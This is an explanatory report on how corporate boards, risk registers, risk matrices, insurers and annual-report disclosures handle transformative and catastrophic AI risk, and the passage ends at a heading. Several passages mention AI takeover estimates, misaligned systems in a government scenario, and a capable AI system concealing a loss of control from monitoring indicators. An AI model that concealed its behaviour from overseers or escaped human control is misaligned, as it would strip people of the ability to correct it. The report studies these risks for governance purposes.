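# How corporate boards oversee unlikely but transformative AI risks

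## What boards do about risk, and what a transformative AI risk is

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors to oversee the business on their behalf. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and monitors dangers that could ruin the company. Many of these are familiar, such as a recession or a factory fire. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, directors have also had to think about AI, which some of the people who build the most capable systems say could overturn economies or kill people on a vast scale. Whether a board can oversee a danger of that kind through its ordinary routine depends first on how much time directors have and what information they receive.

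### Directors, managers and committees

Managers run the company and directors supervise them. Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index* (2025), a yearly survey of boards in the S&P 500 index of large US companies, found that the average board had 10.7 directors. Of these directors, 86% were independent, which roughly means that they had no job at the company and no close business tie to it. The boards met 7.1 times on average in 2025, down from 8.1 in 2015, and about a third met five times or fewer. Among the independent directors, 31% were current or former chief executives and another 28% came from finance.

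Directors serve part-time and rely heavily on what managers tell them, as Jørgensen (2026) pointed out in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*. They therefore have a limited view of the company. Lawyers who advise boards defend this division of labour between directors and managers. The US law firm Wachtell Lipton holds that boards "cannot and should not be involved in day-to-day risk management", and that directors should monitor the key risks, partly through committees, and keep a record in the minutes.

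A committee is a handful of directors who study one subject and report to the rest. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires three: one for audit, one for pay and one for choosing new directors. The audit committee checks the accounts, deals with the outside auditor and usually oversees risk as well. The NYSE rule, quoted in WilmerHale's *Bar Group Asks NYSE to Revise Risk Oversight Rule*, requires this committee to "discuss policies with respect to risk assessment and risk management", while management assesses and manages the risks. The committee need not be the only body that oversees risk, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. Because the duty concerns the process, an audit committee could review the company's method for ranking risks every year and never discuss a particular risk.

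Some boards add a risk committee, which looks at all the main risks together. Spencer Stuart found one at 11% of S&P 500 companies. Regulation explains most of these committees. Among financial companies, 57% have one, compared with 1% of information technology companies. Technology committees, which follow research and large technical investments, are a little more common, at 18%, up from 12% in 2020. They are most common in healthcare, at 45%, and Spencer Stuart found none in communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta.

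Most boards have added AI to the duties of an existing committee. EY's *7 questions boards should ask about 2026 proxy season* reports that companies have usually given AI and cybersecurity to the audit committee. Smaller companies have fewer committees to choose from. In the Russell 3000, a much broader index than the S&P 500, nearly half of companies had three committees or fewer in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). So the directors who hear about AI in detail are often the ones who also review the accounts. In the S&P 500, 59% of audit committee chairs have a financial background.

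### From an employee's warning to a published filing

Suppose an analyst at a bookkeeping software company writes her manager a memo that nobody outside the company can see. She argues that AI agents may do the work of most of the product's users within three years. If she is right, this would be worse for the company than a strong competitor, because the profession that buys its software would shrink to almost nothing.

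Her manager may drop it or pass it on to the staff who run enterprise risk management, the company's process for listing, ranking and treating all its main risks together. They may enter it in the risk register, an internal list with a score, an owner and a response for each risk. The score usually combines likelihood with damage, so an event the staff think very unlikely can rank low. Companies rarely publish their registers.

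Executives then review the highest entries and choose what to report to the directors. Passing risks up from staff to executives and then to the board is called escalation, and the list gets shorter at each level. One audit committee member described a version of it in Tapestry Networks' *Risk oversight* (2013), a summary of discussions among directors. Management kept certain risks within set limits, supplied a chart each month and came to the board "if it was too far out of whack". Looking back, the director called this "false precision", because even a rigorous process can miss a key factor. Such a chart includes only what someone has already decided to measure, so the analyst's warning would not appear on it.

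If the executives do report her risk, it reaches the audit committee as one of many items in the meeting papers. The committee's chair summarizes the discussion for the full board. The board may then order more work, change the company's strategy, or note the matter without acting on it. The meeting papers, and the minutes that record what happened, normally stay private too. Outsiders see them mainly when shareholders obtain them for a lawsuit or investigators publish them after a disaster.

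The public part begins with the annual report, Form 10-K, that US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's Item 105, reprinted by the National Law Review, requires the report's "risk factors" section to discuss the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies must also explain concisely how each risk affects them, according to the rule's text on the legal site FindLaw, but they need not say how probable it is.

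The SEC rewrote Item 105 to get disclosures that fit the particular company and to reduce generic ones, which now go at the end under the heading "General Risk Factors". An AI catastrophe would harm almost every company at once, so for most of them it is the sort of risk the SEC has encouraged them to leave out or put last. The analyst's warning is specific enough for the main list, although lawyers may rewrite it as a sentence about competitors' use of AI.

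Cooley's *Risk Factors*, a law firm's guide for companies going public, explains that Item 105 also applies to Form S-1, which these companies file. UK companies similarly describe their "principal risks" in their annual reports.

US companies also send shareholders a proxy statement before the annual meeting. It describes the directors, the committees and, under the SEC's Item 407(h), "the extent of the board's role in the risk oversight" of the company. Companies can choose how to describe this role. In a passage quoted by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, the SEC said that they could describe oversight by the whole board, a risk committee or the audit committee. SEC staff sent about three dozen letters in 2022 asking companies to disclose more, according to *Staff Comments* (2023), a post for corporate lawyers. Crowe's *SEC focuses on Item 407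 board governance disclosure* lists sample questions, including how the board works with management to "identify significant emerging risks". A shareholder of the bookkeeping company could thus learn from the proxy statement that the audit committee oversees AI, but not whether the committee ever heard of the memo.

### Transformative risk and catastrophic risk

A transformative AI risk is the chance that AI changes the economy or society so much that ordinary business planning fails, with or without a catastrophe. The software company has a bad but ordinary business problem if AI agents replace bookkeepers and little else. The risk is transformative if they replace most office workers within a few years, because the company's forecasts of wages, demand, interest rates and tax would all become unreliable at once.

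A catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI leads to mass death, vast damage or lasting loss of human control. Writers call the risk existential in the extreme case, where humanity dies out or never recovers. Some transformative risks are also catastrophic, but a risk can be one without the other. Rapid automation, for example, could force every company to change its plans without killing anyone. Terrorists could also use AI to design an epidemic that kills millions but leaves the economy working much as before within some years.

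Companies also differ in whether they create these risks or are exposed to them. A company creates a risk when its own product could do the harm. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models, are the clearest case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its Form S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company is exposed to a risk when AI from elsewhere could destroy its market, its workforce or the infrastructure it depends on. The bookkeeping company is exposed, and so is a hospital chain whose systems could fail in an AI-driven cyberattack.

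The two boards have different decisions to make. Directors of a developer can change the chance of a catastrophe by delaying a model, paying for more safety testing or refusing a release. Directors of an exposed company cannot make anyone else's AI safer, but they can hold more cash, keep manual backups and avoid depending on a single supplier. These measures could help in an upheaval that people survive, though they would not help much against an existential catastrophe. A developer may be in both positions. Anthropic told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, and that misbehaving models could undermine that work.

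### The dispute over probability

Corporate risk managers commonly call events of this size "low-probability, high-impact", but some of the people closest to the technology do not consider the probability low. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers, gave a more recent warning. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. In November he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk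 of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would have as little hope as one individual against the US military, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*.

A week later, Christiano told a podcast that the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He based this partly on a one-in-three chance that, unless the industry slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government arrives within a year, according to the interview summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

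The gap between 1% and 10% is larger than it may look to a director. The average tenure on an S&P 500 board is 7.8 years. If the annual risk stayed constant, which neither Christiano nor anyone else has asserted, the total risk over that time would be about 7.5% at 1% a year and about 56% at 10% a year. Only a director who believed the lower figure could reasonably expect to retire before anything happened.

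These numbers are personal judgements, because there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, as an insurer does with fires. They also measure different things. Amodei's, as Nolan reports it, is for the destruction of humanity and has no end date, while Christiano's is for a loss of control that some or most people might survive. Averaging them would therefore be meaningless. A board that treats the risk as "low-probability" still has to defend that assumption, since the chief executive of one leading developer and a director at another both publicly reject it.

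Other researchers expect AI to change society more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and because new drugs can be dangerous. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research by itself, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests. That result applies to the models they tested, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

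Kapoor and colleagues give no probability of catastrophe there, so they do not directly refute Amodei's or Christiano's figures. They also do not expect the effects to be small. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor from the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and both ruined many established companies. They differ from Christiano mostly on speed, which matters a great deal to boards. The average S&P 500 board meets seven times a year, so it would have about 21 meetings if Christiano is right about three years. If change moves at the pace of organisations instead, a board has several rounds of planning in which to notice and adapt.

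### The four steps of registering a risk

A company registers a risk when it names it, estimates it, gives it an owner and brings it to the board for a decision. Each of these four steps can fail separately. Boilerplate such as "AI may adversely affect our business", which almost any company could use unchanged, barely counts as naming because it is too vague to show what to look out for. "AI agents may replace most of our customers' bookkeepers by 2029" is specific enough. An estimate can be a rough range if it is definite enough to compare with other risks. An owner is an executive who must act on the risk and has the means to do so. Finally, the directors must make a choice rather than just hear a presentation, even if they choose to accept the risk.

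| Step | Where it happens inside the company | What outsiders normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the risk | Risk register | Risk factors in the Form 10-K or Form S-1; principal risks in the UK |
| Estimating it | Score or probability in the register | Nothing |
| Giving it an owner | An executive with the duty and the budget to act | The board committee that oversees the subject, from the proxy statement; seldom the executive |
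| Bringing it to the board for a decision | Meeting papers and minutes | Nothing, unless a court case, an inquiry or a director brings it out |

Most public documents therefore cover the first step and part of the third, which makes them limited evidence of what a board discussed. Directors may have spent hours on a danger that their lawyers left out of the annual report, or lawyers may have written a vivid paragraph about catastrophe to guard against lawsuits, without the board discussing it. A director's own statements may not cover the second step either. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but he gave his 10% estimate as a private citizen and said that he was not reporting the board's views, so the public does not know whether the board has an estimate.

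## How risk registers score rare and extreme events

A risk register can cover every step of recording a risk except the board's decision. Companies almost never publish their registers, and even the UK's newer rules on internal controls do not require them to, so outsiders cannot count how many mention an AI catastrophe. Public bodies do publish theirs, however, and many companies use much the same method.

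### What a register contains

Two frameworks shape much of corporate risk management. COSO, a group of US accounting and finance associations, issued its *Enterprise Risk Management* framework in 2017, and the International Organization for Standardization revised its guidelines, ISO 31000, in 2018. Under both, managers should identify risks, judge how serious each one is, choose a response and keep watching for changes. Each organisation chooses its own scoring method, and many use a grid known as a risk matrix.

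The National Patient Safety Agency's *Model matrix* (2026), a template for British health bodies, has the usual design. Staff rate the likelihood of a risk from 1 ("rare") to 5 ("almost certain") and its consequence from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). They multiply the two numbers, and a product of 1 to 3 is graded low, 4 to 6 moderate, 8 to 12 high, and 15 or more extreme. Organisations usually colour the grades from green to red. They use the grade to help decide how far up the organisation to report the risk and whether to accept it.

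Cotswold District Council's *Strategic Risk Register* (2026) has columns for the risk, its owner, its scores, the controls, any further action, the level of risk the council accepts and the date of the last review. One entry is the risk that the council cannot balance its budget in 2026/27. Brent Council's *AI Strategic Risk Register* applies a similar format to AI, and its top financial band covers any loss above £2 million. One of its actions, to identify suitable AI vendors and explore what the council could build itself, has a deadline of 31 July 2026. The format suits problems like these, which someone at the council can act on by a set date.

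Organisations usually respond to a risk by avoiding, reducing, transferring or accepting it. *The Orange Book Management of Risk* (2025), the UK government's guidance for public bodies, describes each response. An organisation avoids a risk by stopping or never starting the activity that causes it, and reduces a risk by changing its likelihood or consequences. It transfers a risk by sharing it through a contract, such as an insurance policy, and accepts a risk when it retains it "by informed decision".

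The bookkeeping software company can reduce some of the consequences of an AI catastrophe, buy insurance and accept the rest. If the risk scores too low to reach the directors, the company accepts it even though no one decided to.

### Two events and their scores

Suppose a company worth $10 billion faces two possible events in the coming year. Event A, a round of refunds after billing errors, has a 60% chance of costing $2 million. Event B, an accident with the company's own technology, has a 0.5% chance of doing $50 billion of damage. For likelihood, the company scores any chance above 50% as a 5 and any chance below 1% as a 1. For impact, it scores a loss of $1 million to $10 million as a 2 and any loss above $250 million as a 5.

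| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 60% | 0.5% |
| Damage | $2 million | $50 billion |
| Likelihood × impact | 5 × 2 | 1 × 5 |
| Score in the register | 10 | 5 |
| Expected loss per year | $1.2 million | $250 million |
| Owners' share of the expected loss | $1.2 million | $50 million |
| Other people's share | None | $200 million |

Expected loss is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage. B's expected loss is about 200 times A's, yet A has twice the score. On the NPSA's grades, A would be "high" and B only "moderate". This order is wrong unless the true chance of B is below about 1 in 42,000 a year, rather than the estimated 1 in 200.

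The bands cause the error by turning large differences in damage into small differences in score. B would do 25,000 times as much damage as A, but its impact score is only two and a half times as high.

The last two rows of the table reflect limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. The owners lose the company's $10 billion value, and the remaining $40 billion of damage falls on victims, lenders and taxpayers. This does not explain why A comes first, since the owners' share of the loss from B is still about 40 times the loss from A. But it does reduce what the owners would pay for safety. Suppose a measure costing $100 million a year would rule out event B. Society would avoid $250 million of expected damage, but the owners would avoid only $50 million, so a board that counted only their losses would reject the measure. The owners' expected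 loss would be the same if the accident did $50 trillion of damage instead of $50 billion.

Many shareholders own shares across the whole market through index funds, so some of the other $40 billion would reach them through their other investments. A single company's risk register leaves out that amount.

Ranking by expected loss also has a weakness, because anyone can multiply an invented probability by a large enough disaster and get a number that exceeds every other on the list. A company that ranked its risks this way might spend its safety budget on whichever disaster an employee had exaggerated most. Putting all the largest losses in a single top band protects against this, but it also hides the difference between a well-supported estimate of a $50 billion loss and a loss of $300 million.

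### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the public version of a classified assessment, covers 89 risks and uses much wider bands. Its likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%, so each band covers chances roughly five times as high as the one before. Its impact bands for economic cost rise tenfold at a time, from millions of pounds to tens of billions.

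These scales would correctly rank event B above event A. The register covers accidents over the next five years. B has a steady 0.5% chance of happening each year, or about 2.5% over five years, which would score 3 for likelihood. Its impact would score 5. A is almost certain to happen at least once in five years but costs only millions, so it would score 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives 15 for B and 5 for A.

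Multiplying scores can mislead even when the bands are wide. A 3% chance of 100 deaths and a 0.15% chance of 2,000 deaths both amount to three expected deaths. On the UK scales, the more likely event would score 3 × 3 = 9 and the deadlier one 1 × 5 = 5. The government plots the two scores on a grid rather than ranking risks by their product, so readers can at least see that the deadlier event is in the top row.

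However, the top row has no upper limit, so every event that kills more than 1,000 people gets the maximum score for deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, and a disaster that killed the entire population would get the same score.

UK officials also set aside highly unlikely variations of a risk before they score it, to keep planning proportionate. They then assess the worst plausible version that remains, which they call the "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) follows a similar rule. For a pandemic, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms, and it puts the chance of this scenario at 5–25%. Officials could well set aside the case of an artificial pathogen that killed most of the people it infected.

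AI is mostly missing from the grid, and none of the 89 risks in the 2025 edition is specifically an AI catastrophe. The government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and it assesses chronic risks by a separate method. The register has since grown to 95 risks. The 2026 guide keeps this division, but officials responsible for a risk must show how AI and other chronic risks could make it worse. The chronic category fits a decade of job losses much better than a sudden loss of control over AI systems, which would be an emergency.

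Scores for familiar dangers can be badly wrong too. In its 2025 grid, the government put water infrastructure failure in the lowest of five impact bands. In 2026 it moved the risk to the highest band, after further analysis found much worse effects on essential services than officials had expected. If officials can misjudge a familiar risk by that much, directors should be wary of any single confident score for AI.

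### Time limits, missing base rates and shared shocks

A likelihood score must refer to a set period. The UK government uses five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, and corporate plans often run for three to five years. Over any of these periods, a danger that may arrive in fifteen years will score close to zero at each review until it is near.

Some forecasts of AI catastrophe cover a period that lets them be scored on a risk register. Christiano's estimate of roughly 10% for an AI takeover within a year would get at least a 4 for likelihood on the UK scale. With a 5 for impact, it would share a cell with a pandemic, among the worst risks the country faces. On the NPSA's template, the same scores would multiply to 20, which is rated "extreme". A company that accepted his estimate would therefore put AI takeover at the top of its register. The method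 would obscure the risk only if the company rated its likelihood "rare". Amodei's figure has no end date, so it can't be assigned to a likelihood band.

The NPSA's guidance gives staff a reason to score an AI takeover as "rare". It tells them to score likelihood by frequency if they can. If not, they should estimate a probability for a set period, and if they can't do that either, they should choose the description that fits best. An AI takeover has no known frequency, and the description for a score of 1, "This will probably never happen", seems to fit an event that has never happened.

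The UK government assesses terrorism and other malicious acts differently, because past frequency is a poor guide to them. Officials weigh what attackers intend, what they are capable of and how vulnerable their targets are. A company could assess AI similarly by asking what the systems can do, what they might try to do and which safeguards would stop them. The answer would still be a judgement, but others could challenge each part of it. The government also gives its scores a confidence rating and draws lines on its risk chart to show the uncertainty. Without that information, a likelihood score of "1" in a company's register could mean either that staff have good evidence the event is rare or that they don't know how likely it is.

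A shock that hits every company at once creates another difficulty, because most responses in a register depend on others being unharmed. If the bookkeeping company loses a data centre, it can rent space in another, borrow from its bank and hire contractors, but if an AI-driven cyberattack disables thousands of companies on the same day, they will all compete for the same space, loans and contractors. Directors also have less to fear from a disaster that ruins their competitors too, because shareholders would have no better-run rival to compare them with. Directors may reasonably say that managing such risks is the government's job.

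A company can prepare for some of the damage from an extreme event without first estimating how likely the event is. The UK government plans for consequences that many risks have in common, such as disruption to essential services. A company that can work for two weeks without its cloud provider is better prepared for an outage, whether the cause is a flood, a bankruptcy or a rogue AI system.

### Cox's criticism of the matrix

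Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that organisations used risk matrices in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, but little rigorous research had tested whether the matrices improve decisions. He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, and can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. He argued that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, because it may rank risks less accurately than chance would.

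A risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a matrix has two bands for likelihood, divided at 50%, and two for damage, divided at $50 million. A 60% chance of losing $15 million is high in likelihood and low in damage, so it is rated medium. A 40% chance of losing $35 million is low in both, so it is rated low. But the expected losses are $9 million and $14 million, so the risk rated low is the larger one. For this pair, the matrix does worse than choosing at random, which would be right half the time. Many companies' risks follow this pattern, with frequent small losses and a few unlikely disasters.

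*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a risk matrix that ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order. The scores are ordinal. Like places in a race, they give the order of events but not the distance between them, so multiplying two scores gives a number with no clear meaning. The paper favours truly quantitative methods, including RISKEE, a tool its authors were developing.

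Redrawing the colours does not solve the problem for extreme events. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains the conditions Cox worked out for a matrix's colours to agree with the underlying numbers. One condition is that every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. The lowest likelihood band begins at zero, so each of its cells includes events with almost no chance of happening and almost no expected loss. None of those cells can therefore be red, however severe the damage. Together with Cox's other conditions, which govern how colours change across the grid, this means they must all be green. A company that followed these rules would have a more consistent matrix, but event B would be in a green cell.

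Talbot (2018), a risk specialist who defends risk matrices, accepts that they can produce misleading ratings when the people using them are inexperienced or biased, or have an agenda. He argues that matrices still keep a workshop on track, make priorities somewhat more consistent and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He adds that critics test the matrix apart from how people use it, which he compares to judging a drug by the dose that kills laboratory animals. He still agrees with much of what the critics found within the limits of their studies.

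Talbot's defence is reasonable for risks that a workshop discusses at length. A manager who knows the billing system can object that a score looks wrong, and the group can correct it. The defence is weaker for rare, extreme events. Talbot also claims that matrices focus decision-makers on the highest-priority risks, but event B's score would keep it off that list. Neither side has shown by experiment that companies with matrices make better or worse decisions than companies without them.

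### Four possible repairs

A company could work through scenarios without scoring them. In June 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five stories about the state of AI in 2030, and deliberately gave no likelihoods. In one, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while misaligned systems, meaning ones that do not act as people intended, pose severe risks. *AI Scenarios 2030* also warns that, without government intervention, AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms". The UK government's risk register, which does give probabilities, leaves out this extreme case.

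Companies can run such exercises themselves. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* suggests that a mixed group of experts combine several long-term risks, write short stories about how these could affect the organisation, extend one story up to 20 years into the future and choose three actions. It tells participants not to limit themselves to what seems likely, but it also warns them against an "overly utopian or dystopian" focus and tells them that the future will probably mix good and bad, as the present does. A facilitator who followed this warning closely would steer the group away from catastrophic scenarios.

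A reverse stress test is harder to steer in this way because it starts from the company's failure and works back to the causes. British regulators have required banks and large insurers to run them since the 2008 financial crisis. Suppose the bookkeeping software company has yearly revenue of $500 million, $400 million in costs that it cannot cut within a year, and $200 million in cash. If it lost 60% of its revenue, it would take in $200 million, spend $400 million and use up its cash in twelve months. The directors would then list what could remove 60% of revenue in a year, which might include a long outage, a fatal security breach and AI agents that do the customers' work. The analyst's memo would be relevant from the start, and the directors would not have to agree on a probability first.

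Directors cannot tell from the test how much to spend on each cause, so they still need at least a rough estimate. The test also ends at the company's failure and leaves out any harm beyond that point, as limited liability does. This hardly matters for a company that sells bookkeeping software. A frontier developer would need a second version of the test that starts from mass harm to the public, because its product could cause such harm while the company survived.

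Another fix is to keep rare or slow-moving dangers on a separate list, so that they are not ranked against routine problems such as billing errors. The UK's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 chronic risks and explains that probabilistic scoring works less well for systemic and enduring problems. Because AI has no score, it avoids a falsely low one, but nobody can compare it with a flood or a power cut. The chapter on AI covers bias, disinformation, job losses, cyberattacks and an arms race between countries, and notes that AI could help to design bioweapons. It does not discuss AI systems escaping human control. The government plans to publish the next analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

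Published lists are also of limited help because many organisations don't use them. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*, published by the BCI, a professional body for business continuity staff, reports that just over 40% of organisations use country or industry risk registers when they look for new threats. The most common source is internal assessment.

For the timing of reviews, the *Orange Book* recommends early-warning indicators and agreed triggers for bringing an urgent matter to the board between its regular discussions. A yearly review may be too slow for AI. The research group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time, and the Government Office for Science reports that this rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. At that pace, the figure would grow roughly fifteenfold between annual reviews.

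The bookkeeping company could choose an indicator closer to its own business, such as the share of monthly accounts that an AI agent completes without correction. The directors might agree to meet within two weeks if the share passed 80%. The trigger matters more than the measurement, because staff can watch a number rise for years without telling anyone. Indicators are less useful for detecting a loss of control over an AI system, because the first clear sign could come too late or a capable system could conceal it.

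A board using all four repairs could start with the reverse stress test, because it requires the least agreement about the future. Directors could then use scenarios to find causes they had missed, and put the worst of these on a separate list with an owner and a trigger for each. These steps would not give the board a reliable probability, but they would lead it to decide what to do about the risk.

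### Insurers and the "transfer" response

The EU's Solvency II rules, which the UK has kept in adapted form, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years, or 1 year in 200. An insurer therefore cannot dismiss a large loss as "rare" without estimating whether its yearly probability exceeds 0.5%. A 1% yearly chance of an AI disaster that would bankrupt the insurer is twice that threshold, and a 10% chance is twenty times it.

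The rule sets capital by the size of the loss at the 1-in-200 point, regardless of how much larger losses beyond that point could be. If an insurer's only exposure were a 0.4% chance of losing $50 billion, the rule would require no capital for it. Switzerland instead uses the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which would require $20 billion for the same exposure. Under either method, the insurer first has to estimate the chance of the loss without any past cases.

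Other companies transfer their own risks to insurers, whose terms are changing. Ordinary liability policies mostly did not mention AI, so they might have covered an AI claim because nothing excluded it. *End Silent AI*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes insurers moving away from this ambiguity, sometimes by covering AI explicitly but more often by excluding it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, when these arise from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses,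 such as text, images and code.

Insurers can choose whether to add these AI exclusions, and a client may still be covered under another policy. According to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), a cyber or property policy might pay for business lost through an AI failure. By July 2026 nobody knew how many insurers had adopted the exclusions. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a Verisk executive and the lawyer Alana McMullin both described strong interest. McMullin expected rapid adoption in most types of policy, but thought some insurers would hold back for fear of losing customers, or would cover AI for a higher premium.

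The exclusions matter most for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot that libels someone or gives dangerous advice. Even without them, insurance would not fully cover event B, because policies pay only up to a limit far below $50 billion, and an insurer can stay solvent only if most of its clients do not claim at once. Anthropic raises the question of insurance capacity in its own filing for investors. A company that lists "insurance" in its register as the response to an extreme AI risk therefore transfers only a small part of that risk, and may transfer none if its policy has one of the new exclusions.

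In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies including directors' and officers' insurance, which helps pay when someone sues a company's leaders. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion applies to the use and development of AI, the company's AI policies and procedures, and any breach of a duty in connection with AI. A director whom shareholders sue for ignoring an AI risk might therefore not be covered. McMullin expects directors' and officers' policies to be among the first where insurers apply AI exclusions aggressively and courts have to decide what the wording means.

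## What annual reports say about AI risk

Annual reports, unlike risk registers, are public, so researchers can count how many companies name AI among their main risks. The number rose steeply after 2022. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) found that 4% of US public companies mentioned AI in the risk factors of their Form 10-K for 2020, and 43% did so for 2024. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) found that the share of UK annual reports naming an AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Most of what companies wrote is about lawsuits, competitors, hackers and software errors. Neither team reported a company warning of an AI catastrophe, but neither searched all the filings it had collected for such warnings.

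### How the two studies worked

The US team, at Maastricht University, downloaded more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. They searched the filings for terms ranging from "chatbot" and "machine learning" to "artificial general intelligence", and recorded the section in which each term appeared. The search produced about 110,000 matches. The team checked 385 of them by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI. They did not measure how many references the search missed, so the true shares may be a little higher.

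A company counts towards the 43% even if it wrote only one sentence about AI risk. The average for 2024 was 2.7 sentences per company, in a section that runs to about 13 pages at the largest US companies.

To analyze the content of the sentences, the team chose 50 companies: the 10 largest US technology companies, 20 companies picked at random, and 20 picked at random from those that first listed AI in their risk factors in 2024 but did not mention it when describing their business. After the team removed headings and vague remarks such as "we use AI", 444 sentences remained. Two researchers independently sorted each sentence into legal, competitive, reputational and societal risks. They agreed on 82% to 95.5% of the sentences, depending on the category, and settled the rest by discussion.

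Jaworski and Sutton collected 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 UK listed companies had published since 2020. Software picked out each passage containing an AI term, plus two paragraphs on either side, which gave 24,189 passages. They then instructed Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash to label a passage as a risk only if the company presented AI as the source of a possible harm. A passage that mentioned AI in one sentence and hackers in another did not qualify unless the company connected the two. A second round of labelling sorted the risks into ten categories and graded how specific each passage was.

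The researchers tested the model on 474 passages that one person had labelled. Of the passages the model labelled as risks, 82% were correct (its precision), and it found 97% of the true ones (its recall). These figures imply that it labelled about 18% more passages as risks than there actually were. The share of reports is probably less inflated, because a report with one correctly labelled passage and one mislabelled one still belongs in the count.

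The test may overstate the model's accuracy, since the person reviewed every disagreement after seeing the model's answer. All the test passages also came from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024, so the model's accuracy on small companies' reports is unknown. Counting only passages that explicitly attribute the risk to AI lowers the 2025 figure from 41.2% to 30.3%, but the growth over time looks much the same.

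### The rise year by year

The Conference Board, a business membership and research organisation, has separately counted the S&P 500 companies that report an AI risk. Its *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* put the share at 12% in 2023 and 72% in 2025. The figure for 2024 was 58%, according to *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025). In April 2026 the Conference Board published a higher figure for 2025, 83%.

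These years are not directly comparable with the Maastricht team's, which are the years the filings cover. Jaworski and Sutton, and apparently the Conference Board, used the year of publication, which is usually a year later. The table lines up the counts by the year most of the reports cover.

| Year covered | US 10-Ks that mention AI anywhere | UK reports that name an AI risk | S&P 500 companies that name an AI risk |
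|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 2.8% | – |
| 2020 | 13.0% | 4.2% | – |
| 2021 | 17.1% | 4.8% | – |
| 2022 | 18.9% | 9.8% | 12% |
| 2023 | 34.9% | 30.4% | 58% |
| 2024 | 50.6% | 41.2% | 72%, later 83% |

ChatGPT came out a few weeks before most companies began writing their reports on 2022. The UK share doubled in those reports, from a low base, while US mentions of AI hardly changed. In the reports on 2023, which most companies published in early 2024, the UK share tripled and the S&P 500 share rose almost fivefold. Growth slowed the following year.

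The trend seems to have continued since. By April, Jaworski and Sutton had collected 339 UK reports for 2026, and 66.4% of them named an AI risk. But these reports came from only 207 companies, and companies that report early in the year may not be typical.

In UK annual reports published in 2022, 22.5% described the company's own use of AI and 4.8% named a risk from it. By 2025, those shares had risen to 45.2% and 41.2%. US companies now mention AI more often as a risk than as part of their business. For 2024, 43% mentioned it in their risk factors, while fewer than 25% mentioned it in the section that describes their business. About a quarter of all US companies presented AI only as a risk.

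### Why the counts disagree

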